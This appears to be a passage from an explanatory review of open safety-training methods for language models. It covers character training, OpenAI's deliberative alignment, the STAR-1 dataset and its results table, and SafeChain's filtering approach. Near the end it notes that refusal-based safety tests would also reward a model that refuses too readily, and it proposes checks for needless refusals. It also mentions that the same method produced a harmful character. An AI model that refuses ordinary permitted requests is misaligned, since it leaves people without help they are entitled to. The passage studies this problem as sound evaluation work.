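The table in Maiya and colleagues' paper doesn't fully support their conclusion that the training reduces general ability only with the harmful character. Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing character and to 47.4 with the loving one, far more than the margin of error. Most other changes were small, and Qwen improved by more than ten points on a test of common sense.

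The researchers acknowledge that they trained only small models and relied on AI judges. GLM 4.5 Air wrote the chosen answers and also judged some of the results, so it may have favored answers that matched its own portrayal of each character. The experiments show that an open group can give a model a lasting manner and a consistent set of stated values, but not that a model trained to care about humanity acts more safely when given tools and a long task. The method also worked for the harmful character, and the researchers restricted access to risky versions.

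### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a reasoning model to consult safety rules before it answers. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a strong model first receives a prompt with the relevant rules and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A reward model filters these responses. The developers then remove the rules from the prompts and train a new model on the filtered examples, so it has to learn to recall the rules itself. OpenAI followed this with reinforcement learning.

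The rules and data belonged to OpenAI, so Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built public substitutes in *STAR-1*. They collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 41,000. They wrote rules for eight categories of harm, based on the published policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and had DeepSeek-R1 reason through each request using the rules for its category. GPT-4o graded the results for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples received full marks on all three, and the team chose 1,000 of them, balanced across categories and sources.

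Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on this data took 45 minutes on eight A5000 chips. The table shows average scores for three models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers.

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |

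Across five models, safety scores rose by about 40 points on average and reasoning scores fell by 1.1. The four safety tests in this average measure refusal and resistance to jailbreaks, so a model that refused too readily would also do well on them.

*SafeChain* (2025) describes a simpler approach that resembles rejection sampling and uses no written rules. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers responded five times to each of 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, one of the sources of Tülu 3's safety data. The researchers kept a prompt only if a safety classifier approved all five responses, then picked one of the responses at random, yielding 40,000 examples. Wang and colleagues found that this larger dataset improved safety much less than theirs did.

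It is still unclear how much the written rules contribute. Wang and colleagues credit their results mainly to reasoning about the rules and strict filtering. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites another study in which short, simple reasoning made models about as safe. Comparing the two datasets can't settle the question, because they differ in prompts, teachers and filters as well as in the use of rules. A fair test would have the same teacher answer the same prompts with and without the rules, and include harmless requests to check for needless refusals.
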